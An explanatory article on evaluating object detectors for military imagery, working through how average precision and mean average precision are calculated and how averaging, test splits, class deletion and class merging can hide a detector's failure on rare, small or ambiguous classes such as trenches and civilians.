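# Detecting rare, small and visually ambiguous classes in military imagery, and how mean average precision can hide failure on them

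## What a detector is asked to find in military images

An object detector is a computer vision model that draws a box around each object it finds in an image and gives the box a class, such as "tank", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Armed forces want detectors for surveillance, threat assessment and target identification. In much of the military literature, object detection is called automatic target detection and recognition. The input is usually a photograph or video frame from a drone, a ground vehicle or a satellite.

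Detectors generally do better on tanks and aircraft than on trenches, insignia, camouflaged soldiers or civilians. Developers often summarize a detector's performance with one number, mean average precision (mAP), which averages a per-class score over every class in the test. A detector can therefore have a respectable mAP even if it nearly always fails on one class.

### From a drone image to boxes on a screen

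A drone image 3,840 pixels wide and 2,160 high spans about 77 metres of ground from side to side if each pixel covers 2 centimetres (the ground sampling distance). It might show a few tanks, some people and a trench.

Before looking for objects, the software from Ultralytics, the company that maintains the current detectors of the widely used YOLO family, by default scales an image to fit inside a square of 640 pixels. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) used the same size in its military benchmark. This image would shrink sixfold, so that each pixel covers 12 centimetres. A tank hull 7 metres long would go from 350 pixels to 58, which is still plenty, but a sleeve patch 8 centimetres wide would go from 4 pixels to less than one. The software can instead process a large image in tiles, but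 only if the user turns that option on.

Next, the network converts the pixels into features, which are grids of numbers where each cell summarises one patch of the image. Early layers capture edges and textures, and deeper layers capture larger patterns such as a turret. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "backbone" and a "neck" that produce these grids at several scales, and a "head" that turns them into candidate boxes. The dense version of the head outputs 8,400 candidates, each with four numbers for the box and one score for every class. The class with the highest score becomes the label, and its score becomes the confidence. A confidence of 0.7 does not mean a 70 per cent chance of being right unless somebody has adjusted the scores against test data.

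Most of the 8,400 candidate boxes lie on empty ground and score close to zero. Those that land on a tank usually form a cluster of near-identical boxes. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, then repeats with the next highest. By default, the Ultralytics software does this only within a class. So if one box on a person is labelled "soldier" at 0.55 and a neighbouring box on the same person is labelled "civilian" at 0.40, NMS keeps both, and the operator sees two labels on one person. If the user turns on suppression across classes, only the "soldier" box remains.

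Finally, Ultralytics' software discards any box whose confidence is below a threshold, 0.25 by default, and keeps at most 300 boxes per image. Whoever configures the system chooses the threshold. According to Ultralytics, raising it gives fewer but more certain predictions, while lowering it gives more predictions and some noise. When the software computes mAP, however, it counts boxes down to a confidence of 0.001, so a trench detected at 0.05 can count toward the published score but never appear to an operator using the default threshold.

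### The YOLO and DETR families

YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is one of two detector families that are common in military tests. It dates from 2016 and uses a single network to predict boxes and classes from the whole image, which made it fast enough for live video. The latest release is YOLO26, from January 2026. In November 2026, Ultralytics was advertising a successor, YOLO27, without a launch date.

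DETR ("detection transformer") appeared in 2020. It starts from a fixed set of "queries" and learns to match each real object with exactly one of them, so there are no duplicate detections to remove. A current example is RF-DETR, which Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) present as the first real-time detector to pass 60 per cent mAP on COCO, the standard civilian benchmark of everyday objects.

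The families are growing together. YOLO26 can run without NMS, although the current software uses NMS unless told otherwise, and according to Roboflow's *What Is YOLO27?* the two larger YOLO27 models will have a DETR-style decoder. (Roboflow makes RF-DETR, so it is describing a competitor.)

### Counting what the detector got right

Scoring a detector requires ground truth, the correct boxes and labels that annotators have added to a set of test images. A program compares each box the detector reports with the true boxes using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Two boxes commonly count as a match if their IoU is at least 0.5.

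IoU is sometimes a poor measure of whether a detector has found an object. Liezenga and colleagues noticed that some of their low scores came from gun barrels. The annotators had included the barrel in the true box, but the detectors, whose civilian training images contained few or no tanks, had left it out. Suppose the hull is 60 pixels long and 30 high, and the barrel adds another 30 pixels of length. A predicted box around the hull alone covers 1,800 of the true box's 2,700 pixels, an IoU of 0.67. That detection counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75, although for an operator the vehicle has been found in both cases.

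A reported box is a true positive if it has the right class and overlaps enough with an object not already matched to another box. Any other reported box is a false positive. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are true positives, and recall is the share of objects that the detector finds.

Suppose the drone image contains ten objects and the detector reports nine boxes above the threshold. Eight fall on real objects (see the table), and the ninth is a bush labelled "soldier".

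| True class | Present | Box with correct class | Box with wrong class | No box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Soldier | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Engineering vehicle | 1 | 0 | 1 (as "tank") | 0 |
| Civilian | 1 | 0 | 1 (as "soldier") | 0 |
| Trench | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Six of the nine boxes are right, so precision is 67 per cent. The detector found six of the ten objects, so recall is 60 per cent. Neither figure is alarming, but recall by class is 100 per cent for tanks, 67 per cent for soldiers, and zero for the engineering vehicle, the civilian and the trench. Precision is undefined for those last three classes because the detector never reported any of them, which makes the denominator zero.

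Moving the threshold changes these numbers without changing the detector. If the detector had put a box on the trench with a confidence of 0.18, lowering the threshold to 0.15 would include it, perhaps along with two more boxes on bushes. Recall would rise to 70 per cent and precision would fall to 7 in 12, or 58 per cent. Average precision, the per-class score that is averaged to give mAP, summarises the trade-off between recall and precision across all thresholds.

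### Missed objects and mislabelled ones

When recall is calculated, a soldier the detector doesn't box and a civilian it labels "soldier" both count as not found, though they are very different failures for the person using the output.

When a detector misses an object, nothing prompts the operator to look at that part of the frame, and an operator with hours of video to review may well not look. A mislabelled object still draws the operator's attention to the right place, where they can zoom in and correct the label. But if they trust the label, the error gives them false information, which a miss does not. How much this matters depends on which classes are confused. Labelling a civilian as a soldier can get someone killed, whereas labelling an engineering vehicle as a tank is tolerable for many purposes because it is still an armoured vehicle.

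The two failures also affect the score differently. In the scene above, labeling the engineering vehicle as a tank lowers recall for engineering vehicles and reduces precision for tanks to 4 in 5. Missing the trench lowers recall only for trenches. The two failures also need different fixes. A lower confidence threshold may recover a missed object, but it will not correct a civilian confidently labeled as a soldier.

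Some tests do not measure whether a detector can tell military targets from civilian ones. Liezenga and colleagues scored only two classes, "person" and "vehicle", so their results show how well a detector finds people and vehicles, but not whether it can tell a soldier from a civilian or a battle tank from a family car. The broad classes made sense because they were testing detectors trained on civilian data, which had no "tank" class. They acknowledge that a human operator would have to judge the threat.

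### Rare, small and ambiguous classes

The classes that cause trouble do so for different reasons, and it is worth keeping the reasons apart because they respond to different remedies.

Armoured engineering vehicles, which clear mines and obstacles, are a typical rare class. Armies own far fewer of them than tanks, so fewer photographs exist, and a training set might hold thousands of tanks and thirty engineering vehicles. "Rare" here means that the dataset contains few examples, so someone with access to an engineering battalion could greatly reduce the shortage by photographing its vehicles for an afternoon.

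The COCO convention calls an object small when it covers less than 32 × 32 pixels in the image, so the same tank is large in a photograph taken from the roadside and small in one taken from a drone high above. A sleeve patch is small at nearly any distance from which a drone would photograph a soldier. If each example of a patch is a single smeared pixel, adding more examples will not help much, but higher resolution might.

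A trench can be visually ambiguous without being small or rare. It may be the longest object in the image, yet a detector can still confuse it with a drainage ditch, which may have the same dark line, shadow and bank of dug earth. Telling soldiers from civilians is harder. A helmet, weapon or patch may be all that distinguishes a soldier from a farmer in a dark jacket with a tool over one shoulder, and those details may cover only a few pixels or be on the far side of the body. Sometimes the image doesn't show the difference at all, because whether someone is a civilian depends on their status and conduct, and clothing is only a clue. In those cases the annotator also had to guess, and that guess was recorded as ground truth.

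One object can have several of these problems at once. Engineering vehicles are scarce and many are built on tank hulls, so a detector trained on few examples will tend to label them as tanks. A small patch may be the only thing that distinguishes one army's soldiers from another's, so a detector that misses the patch can't tell which army a soldier belongs to.

### Why military training images are scarce

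More data would help with at least some of this, but it is hard to get. Jeong and Noh (2025), of South Korea's Defense Agency for Technology and Quality, report in *A Survey of Object-Detection Datasets Applied to Defense Environments* that classification rules and security restrictions keep most real military imagery away from researchers. They reviewed ten public civilian datasets as possible substitutes and found that ships, aircraft and vehicles were common enough. In the aerial photographs, tanks, armoured vehicles and military jets were mostly rare, although one collection is devoted to military aircraft, and truly camouflaged or deliberately concealed equipment was underrepresented. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) adds that data is also scarce because many of the scenes of interest show rare events or controlled equipment,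 and that public sources offer little variety.

Researchers assemble what military images they can from the web. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of attacks on military detectors, combined public online resources into a set of 1,456 images with 2,438 labelled objects in three classes. COCO has 328,000 images and 2.5 million labelled objects, about a thousand times as many objects. *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026) instead uses a ready-made set from the data-sharing site Kaggle, KIIT-MiTA, which contains drone images with seven military classes. Web photographs probably also lean towards easy cases, because people publish pictures in which the tank is close, sharp and centred, and few in which a soldier is hard to see.

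Purpose-made collections exist, but their owners rarely share them. Liezenga and colleagues tested on one called STORE, which a European consortium recorded at two sites, in France and Norway. Only the consortium's partners can use it. Its 3,316 frames come from just 80 videos, so many of them must show the same vehicles in the same places.

Results on STORE give a measure of how far civilian training carries over to military images. The best detector, a version of RT-DETR with no military training, reached 29.3 per cent mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and 15.9 per cent averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Robinson and colleagues list a smaller RT-DETR at 49 per cent on COCO by the second, stricter measure. The two test sets differ in too many ways for the gap to be a clean estimate of what military data would add, and the gun barrels account for some of it. Further training on VisDrone,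 a civilian set of drone images from Chinese cities, raised the best detector's score on images taken from the air from 18.7 to 25.8 per cent (at an IoU threshold of 0.5), but lowered it on images taken from the ground from 29.7 to 21.9 per cent. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that training on military images is still necessary. Their task had only two broad classes, and neither covered trenches or sleeve patches.

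## How average precision is calculated and what the mean conceals

The best detector's score on STORE, 29.3 per cent, is the mean of two average precision (AP) scores, one for people and one for vehicles. Each AP measures performance on a single class. Calculating one by hand makes it easier to see what the mean can hide.

### One class, worked by hand

Suppose a test set contains five trenches and a detector draws six boxes labelled "trench". The scoring program sorts the boxes by confidence, highest first, and checks each one against the ground truth. It recalculates precision and recall after every box.

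| Rank | Confidence | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | right | 1/1 = 100% | 1/5 = 20% |
| 2 | 0.44 | wrong | 1/2 = 50% | 1/5 = 20% |
| 3 | 0.33 | right | 2/3 = 67% | 2/5 = 40% |
| 4 | 0.21 | wrong | 2/4 = 50% | 2/5 = 40% |
| 5 | 0.12 | wrong | 2/5 = 40% | 2/5 = 40% |
| 6 | 0.05 | right | 3/6 = 50% | 3/5 = 60% |

Going down the table is the same as lowering the confidence threshold step by step. Precision plotted against recall gives the precision-recall curve, and AP is the area under it. Recall only moves when a box is right, so the area consists of one strip per trench found. Each strip is a fifth wide and as high as the precision at that point. If the test set holds G objects of the class, then

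AP = (1/G) × (the sum of the precisions at the correct boxes)

The three hits came at precisions of 1, 2/3 and 1/2. These add up to 2.17, and dividing by five gives an AP of 43.3 per cent. The two trenches that never got a box add nothing to the sum but still count in G. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013), which ranks patients instead of boxes, defines the same quantity as an integral of precision over recall.

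A wrong box lowers AP only if a correct one ranks below it. The detector could label a hundred bushes "trench" below rank 6, and AP would still be 43.3 per cent. AP is also unstable for classes with few examples. If the box at rank 6 had landed a little to one side and missed its trench, AP would have been ten points lower, at 33.3 per cent.

### The PASCAL VOC and COCO versions

Precision can go up again further down the list, as it does between ranks 5 and 6, so real curves zigzag. Benchmarks smooth them by interpolation. At each level of recall r, they replace the measured precision with the highest precision at that recall or any greater one:

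p_interp(r) = max p(r′) over all r′ ≥ r

Interpolation leaves the area unchanged for the five trenches, because precision at the hits already falls steadily. It matters when a wrong box ranks high. Suppose a class has two objects and three boxes, which in ranked order are wrong, right and right. The hits have precisions of 1/2 and 2/3, for a plain AP of 58.3 per cent. Interpolation raises the 1/2 to 2/3 and AP to 66.7 per cent. In *One Metric to Measure them All*, Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020) call AP problematic for classes with few examples because the strips are wide, so changing the height of one moves the total a lot. COCO has such classes too, including toasters, with nine in its 2017 validation set.

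Benchmarks also differ in how they measure the area. PASCAL VOC, an annual contest on twenty everyday classes that ended in 2012, originally took the mean of the interpolated precision at eleven recall levels (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1). *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) sets out this calculation step by step. For the trenches, precision is 1 at three levels, 2/3 at two, 1/2 at two and zero at four, so the mean is 48.5 per cent. *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) describes the eleven-level method as a rough approximation and notes that VOC 2012 used the true area, which would be 43.3 per cent for the trenches. COCO uses 101 levels and would give 43.9 per cent.

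Those differences are tolerable for a class the detector handles moderately well, but the eleven-point version can be very inaccurate for a class it mostly misses. Suppose there are 100 trenches, and the detector's top-ranked box is correct but it never finds another. The true area under the precision-recall curve is 1 per cent. The eleven-point method counts precision as 100 per cent at zero recall and as zero at the other ten levels, so AP is 9.1 per cent. COCO's method gives 2.0 per cent. VOC's organisers dropped the eleven-point method in 2010 because it was too crude to separate methods with low AP.

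COCO's headline score also averages AP over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Suppose the three correct trench boxes overlap the true ones with IoUs of 0.82, 0.71 and 0.56, in rank order. All three count at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.55, for an AP of 43.3 per cent. Two count at 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7 (33.3 per cent), one counts at 0.75 and 0.8 (20 per cent), and none count at the last three. The average is 22.7 per cent. A reader who sees only that figure can't tell whether the detector misses most trenches or finds them but draws inaccurate boxes.

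The terms "AP" and "mAP" are also used inconsistently. COCO's evaluation code prints the mean over all classes under the label "Average Precision", so a column headed "AP" in a paper that uses this code may already be mAP. Elsewhere, "mAP" sometimes refers to averaging over IoU thresholds.

### Losing one class out of many

Mean average precision is the plain mean of the per-class scores. With C classes,

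mAP = (AP₁ + AP₂ + … + AP_C) / C

If a class's AP falls from *a* to zero, mAP therefore falls by *a*/C. The table shows this effect for a detector that scores 92 per cent on every class and then drops to zero on one.

| Classes | Fall in mAP (points) | mAP afterwards | Highest mAP possible with one class at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.7 | 61.3% | 66.7% |
| 7 | 13.1 | 78.9% | 85.7% |
| 12 | 7.7 | 84.3% | 91.7% |
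| 80 | 1.15 | 90.85% | 98.75% |

The more classes a dataset has, the less one class's failure lowers the mean. If average precision fell by 92 points on one class and stayed the same on the others, the mean would fall by about 31 points on the *AutoDetect* image set, which has three classes, by about 13 points on KIIT-MiTA, which has seven, and by 1.15 points on COCO, which has 80. A 31-point fall would be obvious, but a fall of 1.15 points could pass for ordinary variation between two training runs.

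Most readers never see a fall in mAP because they have one published score and nothing to compare it with. An mAP of 84.3 per cent over twelve classes could mean eleven classes at 92 per cent and one at zero, or all twelve at 84.3. A score proves that every class is above zero only if it exceeds 100 × (C − 1)/C, which is the mAP when one of C classes is at zero and the rest are perfect. The last column of the table gives this threshold. Few detectors exceed it. An mAP of 60 per cent on COCO, roughly what RF-DETR reaches, could arithmetically mean that 32 of the 80 classes are at zero and the rest are perfect. That is surely not what happens, but confirming it requires evidence other than the mAP.

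The rule also means that losing a class lowers mAP least when the detector was already weakest on that class. In a set of twelve classes, a detector that scores 43.3 per cent on trenches would lose only 3.6 points of mAP if it stopped finding them altogether. Suppose it scores 80 per cent on each of the other eleven classes, and a new version raises those to 84 but no longer finds any trenches. Its mAP would rise from 76.9 to 77.0 per cent, and the developer could truthfully report a small improvement.

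### Two detectors with the same AP

A score for trenches alone would expose that loss. It can still be ambiguous, though, because AP folds precision and recall into one number. Take ten trenches and two detectors:

- Detector A draws five boxes, all of them on trenches. Five hits at a precision of 1, divided by ten, give an AP of 50 per cent.
- Detector B draws twenty boxes, alternately wrong and right, and finds all ten trenches. Ten hits at a precision of 1/2, divided by ten, also give 50 per cent.

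Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, made the same point with three hypothetical detectors on one image. One found half the objects without error. Another found all of them but drew a near-duplicate box beside each, which non-maximum suppression failed to remove. The third was in between, with precision falling as recall rose. All three had an AP of 50 per cent. Telling them apart requires looking at their precision-recall curves, which is a lot of work for a benchmark with 200 classes.

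Detector A is dangerous for someone planning a vehicle route because five trenches are missing from the map. An operator using detector B can delete the ten false boxes and have a complete map. But if the boxes go onto a target list that nobody checks carefully, B's false boxes are the bigger problem. Changing the threshold would not help with either detector. Lowering A's would add no boxes. B's precision is about 50 per cent at every threshold, so raising the threshold would lose trenches without making the remaining boxes more reliable.

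### All thresholds against one

AP is calculated over the whole ranked list of detections, but a system in the field runs at one confidence threshold. At the default threshold of 0.25, the operator in the first example sees two of the five trenches and one false alarm. The operator does not see the third trench, which was detected with a confidence of 0.05, but it still adds ten points to AP.

AP depends only on how the boxes are ranked by confidence. If all six confidences are divided by ten, the order stays the same and AP is still 43.3 per cent, but the top box now has a confidence of 0.061 and the operator sees no trenches at all. Oksuz and colleagues point out that the scores could be as low as 0.01 with no effect on AP, provided the order holds. If a detector is less confident about classes it has rarely seen in training, which seems likely, a single threshold for all classes will remove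 a larger share of detections from those classes, and mAP will not change.

AP also does not help anyone choose the threshold. Discarding boxes can never raise AP, so the best setting for a benchmark is to keep them all, as Oksuz and colleagues observe. Suppose the trench detector returns boxes down to rank 50 and finds the last two trenches at ranks 40 and 50. Precision is 10 per cent at both ranks, and AP rises from 43.3 to 47.3 per cent. But the detector also returns 42 more false boxes, which hardly any operator would accept for two more trenches.

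Differences in confidence cut-offs made AP scores hard to compare in at least one competition, a 2022 contest to detect dividing cells in microscope images of tumours. According to *Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species* (2023), every entry's precision-recall curve stopped before precision reached zero, probably because the teams had discarded low-confidence boxes early to save computing time. AP is usually calculated by counting the missing part of the curve as zero, so the runner-up gained AP by using a lower cut-off than the winner, although the winner's curve was clearly better. Averaging only over the recall each entry reached would have been no fairer, because it would have favoured the teams that discarded the most boxes.

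### Why the unweighted mean is better than the alternatives

mAP hides less than the other obvious averages because it gives every class the same weight, so a class with ten examples counts as much as one with six hundred. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the reason for averaging class by class is to stop over-represented classes from dominating the result.

Plain accuracy can't be calculated for object detection because it requires a count of true negatives, and nobody can count all the places where there might have been a tank but wasn't. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) excludes the ROC curve, a standard tool for judging classifiers, from object detection for the same reason. The nearest substitute for accuracy is the share of all objects that the detector finds and labels correctly at its working threshold. Another option is to average the AP scores, weighting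 each class by its number of objects. An invented test set of 1,000 objects shows how far apart these measures can be.

| Class | Objects | Found and labelled correctly | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 600 | 576 | 95% |
| Soldier | 300 | 276 | 90% |
| Civilian | 60 | 45 | 70% |
| Engineering vehicle | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Trench | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The detector finds 917 of the 1,000 objects, or 91.7 per cent. The count-weighted average of the AP scores is 90.0 per cent. The unweighted mean, mAP, is 63.0 per cent, the only one of the three figures low enough that it would make a buyer suspect a problem. If the detector were as good on trenches as on tanks, the count-weighted average would rise by just under one point and mAP by 19 points.

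Rare classes may even pull mAP down further than they should. A detector that finds 540 of 600 tanks and draws ten false boxes has a precision of 98 per cent. One that finds 9 of 10 trenches has the same recall, but if it also draws ten false boxes, its precision is 47 per cent. Part of the gap between a common and a rare class can therefore come from how many examples of each the test set contains. In VOC 2012, "person", by far the most common class, dropped from tenth of twenty classes to third from last after a correction for class frequency.

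Equal weighting is still crude. Civilians count the same as engineering vehicles, regardless of the consequences of a mistake. The weights also depend on how the developer defines the classes. Splitting "tank" into eight classes by tank model would cut the trench class's share of the score from a fifth to a twelfth, with no change in what the detector can do.

### FashionFail's case for weighting

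Velioglu, Chan and Hammer (2024), in *FashionFail*, decided against mAP's equal weighting of classes. They were testing detectors on product photographs from an online shop, with 22 categories and one item per picture. Only one of the 1,001 test images showed an umbrella, and they argued that a model that happened to get it right could significantly inflate mAP. A perfect AP for umbrellas would add 100/22, or 4.5 points, for a single photograph. They therefore weighted each class by its share of the test set, which reduces the umbrella's contribution to at most 0.1 points. Shoes make up 33 per cent of the dataset, so they determine about a third of the weighted score.

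(Their printed formula also divides the weighted sum by the number of classes. That would cap every score at about 4.5 per cent, yet they report 93.4 for one model, so the division is presumably a slip.)

The concern about noise is valid. One photograph can't establish how well a detector finds umbrellas, and it is hard to defend giving that result the same weight as one based on several hundred shoes. But weighting classes by count leaves the umbrella result just as unreliable and ensures that it hardly affects the mean, whether the model succeeds or fails. That may be fine for a shop if the common products are also the ones customers look for. The counts in a military dataset mostly reflect what could be photographed, and ten trenches among a thousand objects do not mean that trenches matter a sixtieth as much as tanks. A better response to an unreliable score is to collect more test examples,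 or at least to report the number of examples beside it.

Weighting by count can also expose a failure if the failing class is common. The existing fashion models did reasonably well on coats and jackets but failed entirely on shoes, and the best scored only 22.2 per cent on the weighted measure. On the invented military set, where the failing class is the rarest, the same weighting raises the score from 63 to 90 per cent.

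### What a per-class table would fix

Velioglu and colleagues also published the AP of every class, with the number of test examples in brackets. Readers can therefore pick out the shoe class and discount the umbrella class themselves, and how the mean is weighted matters much less. The mean hides a failing class mainly when it is reported alone.

Developers rarely have a technical reason to omit per-class scores. To produce its headline score on 80 classes, COCO's evaluation code stores a precision for each class at 101 recall levels and ten IoU thresholds, or 80,800 values. It then prints twelve averages, none of them for a single class. A few extra lines of code would print the per-class scores, which are already in memory. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmeval.metrics.coco_detection*, a widely available alternative, has an option for class-wise results that is off by default.

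The dilution by *a*/C is arithmetic, but it hides a class's result only when the mean is published without a table of the C individual APs. Such a table would not remove the ambiguity within each AP, which comes from the formula. A row that reads "trench, 50 per cent" could describe either detector A or detector B, and it does not show whether an operator would see any of the boxes. The row also needs precision and recall at the working threshold. An AP of exactly zero is clearer because it means that no box labelled "trench", at any confidence the program counted, overlapped a real one closely enough to match.

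## How test design can remove the hardest objects from the score

Developers choose which classes to test and which objects to count before they average any scores, so a per-class table can cover only those classes and objects. Their reasons are usually sensible, but the objects they leave out are often the hardest to detect.

### Classes with no test examples

A class can disappear from the score without anyone deciding to remove it. In *Розпізнавання і класифікація військової техніки методами комп'ютерного зору*, a student project at the National University of Kyiv-Mohyla Academy, Антощук (Antoshchuk, 2025) trained YOLO detectors to recognise military vehicles, mainly in footage from public road cameras. The dataset had 4,857 labelled objects in 14 classes, from 981 main battle tanks down to 44 engineer vehicles and a single drone. Antoshchuk kept the drone as an experiment, found that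 the metrics were identical with and without it, and concluded that YOLO neglects such classes.

A simpler explanation may lie in the scoring code. Developers divide a dataset into a training set for teaching the detector, a validation set for checking progress and a test set for the final score. A single drone can be in only one of the three. Ultralytics' code averages only over classes with at least one labelled object in the images being scored. If the drone was in the training set, the score was a mean over 13 classes in both runs.

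If the drone had been among the scored images, mAP would have been noticeably lower. The detector would have had no other drone to learn from, and the code gives zero to a class that has labelled objects but no predictions. The project's best standard YOLO model reached 69.5 per cent mAP. If that was a mean over 13 classes, adding a fourteenth at zero would have cut it to 64.5 per cent.

COCO's evaluation code gets the same result in a different way, by recording −1 for an absent class and leaving every −1 out of the mean. Some rule of this kind is unavoidable, because AP divides by the number of objects in the class, which here is zero. But it also means that false alarms for that class do not lower mAP. If the scored images contain no drones, a detector could label every bird "drone" and its mAP would stay the same in both programs.

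A reader who sees 14 classes in a dataset's description will naturally assume that the mean covers all 14, and even a per-class listing may not correct this. Facebook's *Source code for detectron2.evaluation.coco_evaluation*, part of a widely used detection toolkit, at least marks a class without a score as "NaN" (not a number). Ultralytics' software leaves the class out of its summary table. It also produces an array called "maps" with one score per class, which is more misleading. The code fills the array with the overall mean, then overwrites the entries for the classes it has measured. Anyone who looked up the untested drone there would find the average of the other classes presented as the drone's score.

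### Scores for the common classes only

Developers sometimes leave rare classes out of the score on purpose. *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues, 2026) describes a ship detector trained to run on board a satellite, so that the satellite could send down only the useful parts of each image. An expert had labelled 43 classes of vessel in 68 satellite scenes of harbours, coasts and canals. The detector scored 68.9 per cent mAP over the ten most common classes and 50.6 per cent over all classes.

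The main reason given for using ten classes is that performance on the rare ones is hard to measure. Four classes make up 80 per cent of the vessels, while each of the 33 rarest has less than 1 per cent. The ten most common classes cover 91 per cent of the 1,596 vessels in the test set. The type of ship also mattered little, since the satellite only has to detect that a ship is there.

Together, the two scores give a rough estimate of performance on the classes that the ten-class figure leaves out. If the wider mean covers the 33 classes present in the test set, the other 23 average about 43 per cent, which is well below the common classes but far from zero. Those 23 classes share roughly 144 vessels, or about six each, so a handful of ships could put some classes at 100 per cent and others at zero. Readers can make this calculation because Goudemant and colleagues publish both means, rather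 than only the ten-class mean of 68.9.

The ten-class score was still good enough for comparing versions of the detector. Compressing the detector to run on the satellite's hardware lowered the ten-class score to 59.0 per cent and the score for the wider set of classes to 43.4 per cent, a loss of about a seventh in each case.

Even the score over "all classes" omits ten of the 43 vessel classes the detector was trained on, because the test set has no examples of them. The researchers cut each scene into square tiles and assigned blocks of neighbouring tiles to training, validation or test, so that the same ship would not normally appear in two of these sets. The rarest types occur in only a few scenes, so no such split can put them in all three. The training set contains all 43 classes, but the validation set contains only 32 and the test set 33.

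The Kyiv project's best detector had an mAP of 72.4 per cent on a military dataset. Антощук concluded from a table of the classes it confused that it clearly recognised main battle tanks, helicopters, logistics vehicles, non-military vehicles and aircraft, but distinguished the rest poorly. Those are the five most common classes in the dataset. A test that scored only those classes would presumably give an mAP well above 72.4 per cent, while leaving out every class the detector struggled with.

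### Deleting weak classes

A developer can also delete a class from the dataset, so the detector never learns it. *Two-Stage Dataset Curation via Class Pruning*, a 2026 study by Chen, Fang and Saniie from the Illinois Institute of Technology, did this with the FLIR thermal dataset. The dataset labels 16 classes of object, mostly things a driver would see on the road, in images from a heat-sensing camera.

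They first deleted six classes with very few examples. The training set contained five trains and four dogs, and the largest of the six classes, skateboards, had 29 examples. This step is easy to defend because trains, dogs, deer and scooters had no validation examples, so they could not have counted towards a mean calculated on the validation set.

Next they trained detectors on the remaining ten classes and deleted the three with the weakest results: trucks, hydrants and "other vehicle". Scarcity does not explain this choice, since hydrants had 1,095 training examples, almost as many as motorcycles (1,116), which they kept. The table shows mAP@0.5 before and after the deletion for four sizes of the same YOLO model. The last column is calculated from their scores.

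| Model size | Ten classes | Seven classes | Mean AP of the three deleted classes that would explain the whole rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 49.3% | 63.0% | 17.2% |
| Small | 54.2% | 68.2% | 21.6% |
| Medium | 59.1% | 72.5% | 27.7% |
| Large | 59.5% | 72.8% | 28.7% |

Dropping the lowest scores raises a mean even if the detector has not changed, so the rise may not come from the better data and reduced confusion between classes to which Chen and colleagues attribute it. The nano model's ten APs add up to 492.6 points. If the three weak classes contributed 51.5 of those, or 17.2 each, the other seven already averaged 63.0 per cent before the deletion and did not improve after it. If the three averaged less than 17.2, the other seven got worse.

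The study describes the precision-recall curves of the three deleted classes as shallow, with little area beneath them, so much of the rise surely comes from dropping low scores from the mean. Comparing the same seven classes before and after the deletion would show how much, but the results table compares a mean over ten classes with a mean over seven. The same problem undermines the study's conclusion that deleting classes helped more than using a larger model. Going from the nano to the large model raised the ten-class score by 10.3 points on an unchanged test, while the nano model's 13.8-point gain from deleting three classes was measured on an easier one.

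Trucks are still on the road, but the seven-class detector is meant to treat them as background, so labelling a truck "car" counts as a false alarm. That may be acceptable in a system meant only to find cars and pedestrians, and Chen and colleagues hope to restore the deleted classes once they have more images. But the procedure deletes classes that score low, so a military developer who followed it would delete trenches long before tanks.

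### Merging classes

Merging classes keeps the objects in the test but no longer measures whether the detector can tell them apart. Антощук combined labels for individual models into broader types, so that the BMP-2 and BMP-3 both became infantry fighting vehicles and the T-90 became a main battle tank. This let the project pool several small public datasets, and someone counting vehicles on a road may not need the exact model. Some merges lose even less useful detail. Ultralytics notes that the VisDrone drone dataset labels a person standing or walking "pedestrian" and a person in any other posture "people", a distinction most users could do without.

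Merging civilian and military vehicles into "vehicle" is much more serious. Suppose a test set contains 90 military trucks and 10 civilian ones, and a detector finds all 100 but labels every one "military truck". AP for civilian trucks is zero. AP for military trucks is about 90 per cent if the mistakes are spread evenly through the ranking, so mAP is about 45 per cent. If the two classes are merged, the same 100 boxes score 100 per cent. This error could not have lowered a score on the European STORE benchmark, which has a single vehicle class.

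The ship study measured how much merging all classes into one can change the score on real images. On the same test images, the same detector scored 50.6 per cent mAP over all classes and 86.1 per cent AP with the class labels ignored. At the working threshold, one in seven detected ships was given the wrong type, and the merged score counts none of these as errors.

Merging classes also removes the equal weight that mAP gives each class. If a ship type makes up less than 1 per cent of the vessels, missing every example lowers the merged recall by less than one percentage point. A single setting in COCO's evaluation code makes it ignore all class labels.

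Catch-all classes can hide confusion in a similar way. The Kyiv project's "non-military / undetermined" class covers any vehicle that does not fit the other 13 classes, including both family cars and military vehicles of unlisted types. If the detector mistakes one of those military vehicles for a civilian one and assigns it to this class, the classification still counts as correct.

### Objects marked "difficult" or "ignore"

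Annotators can also exempt individual objects from scoring. In the PASCAL VOC contest, they could mark an object as "difficult", and the scoring program then ignored it. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2012 (VOC2012) Development Kit* (Everingham and Winn, 2012) gives the example of an object that is "clearly visible but unidentifiable without substantial use of context".

Ignoring an object means removing it from the total that the detector should find and discarding any box that matches it, so the score is the same whether the detector finds the object or misses it. This is fair when the annotators were unsure themselves, because counting the object would make the score depend on how well the detector reproduced their guesses.

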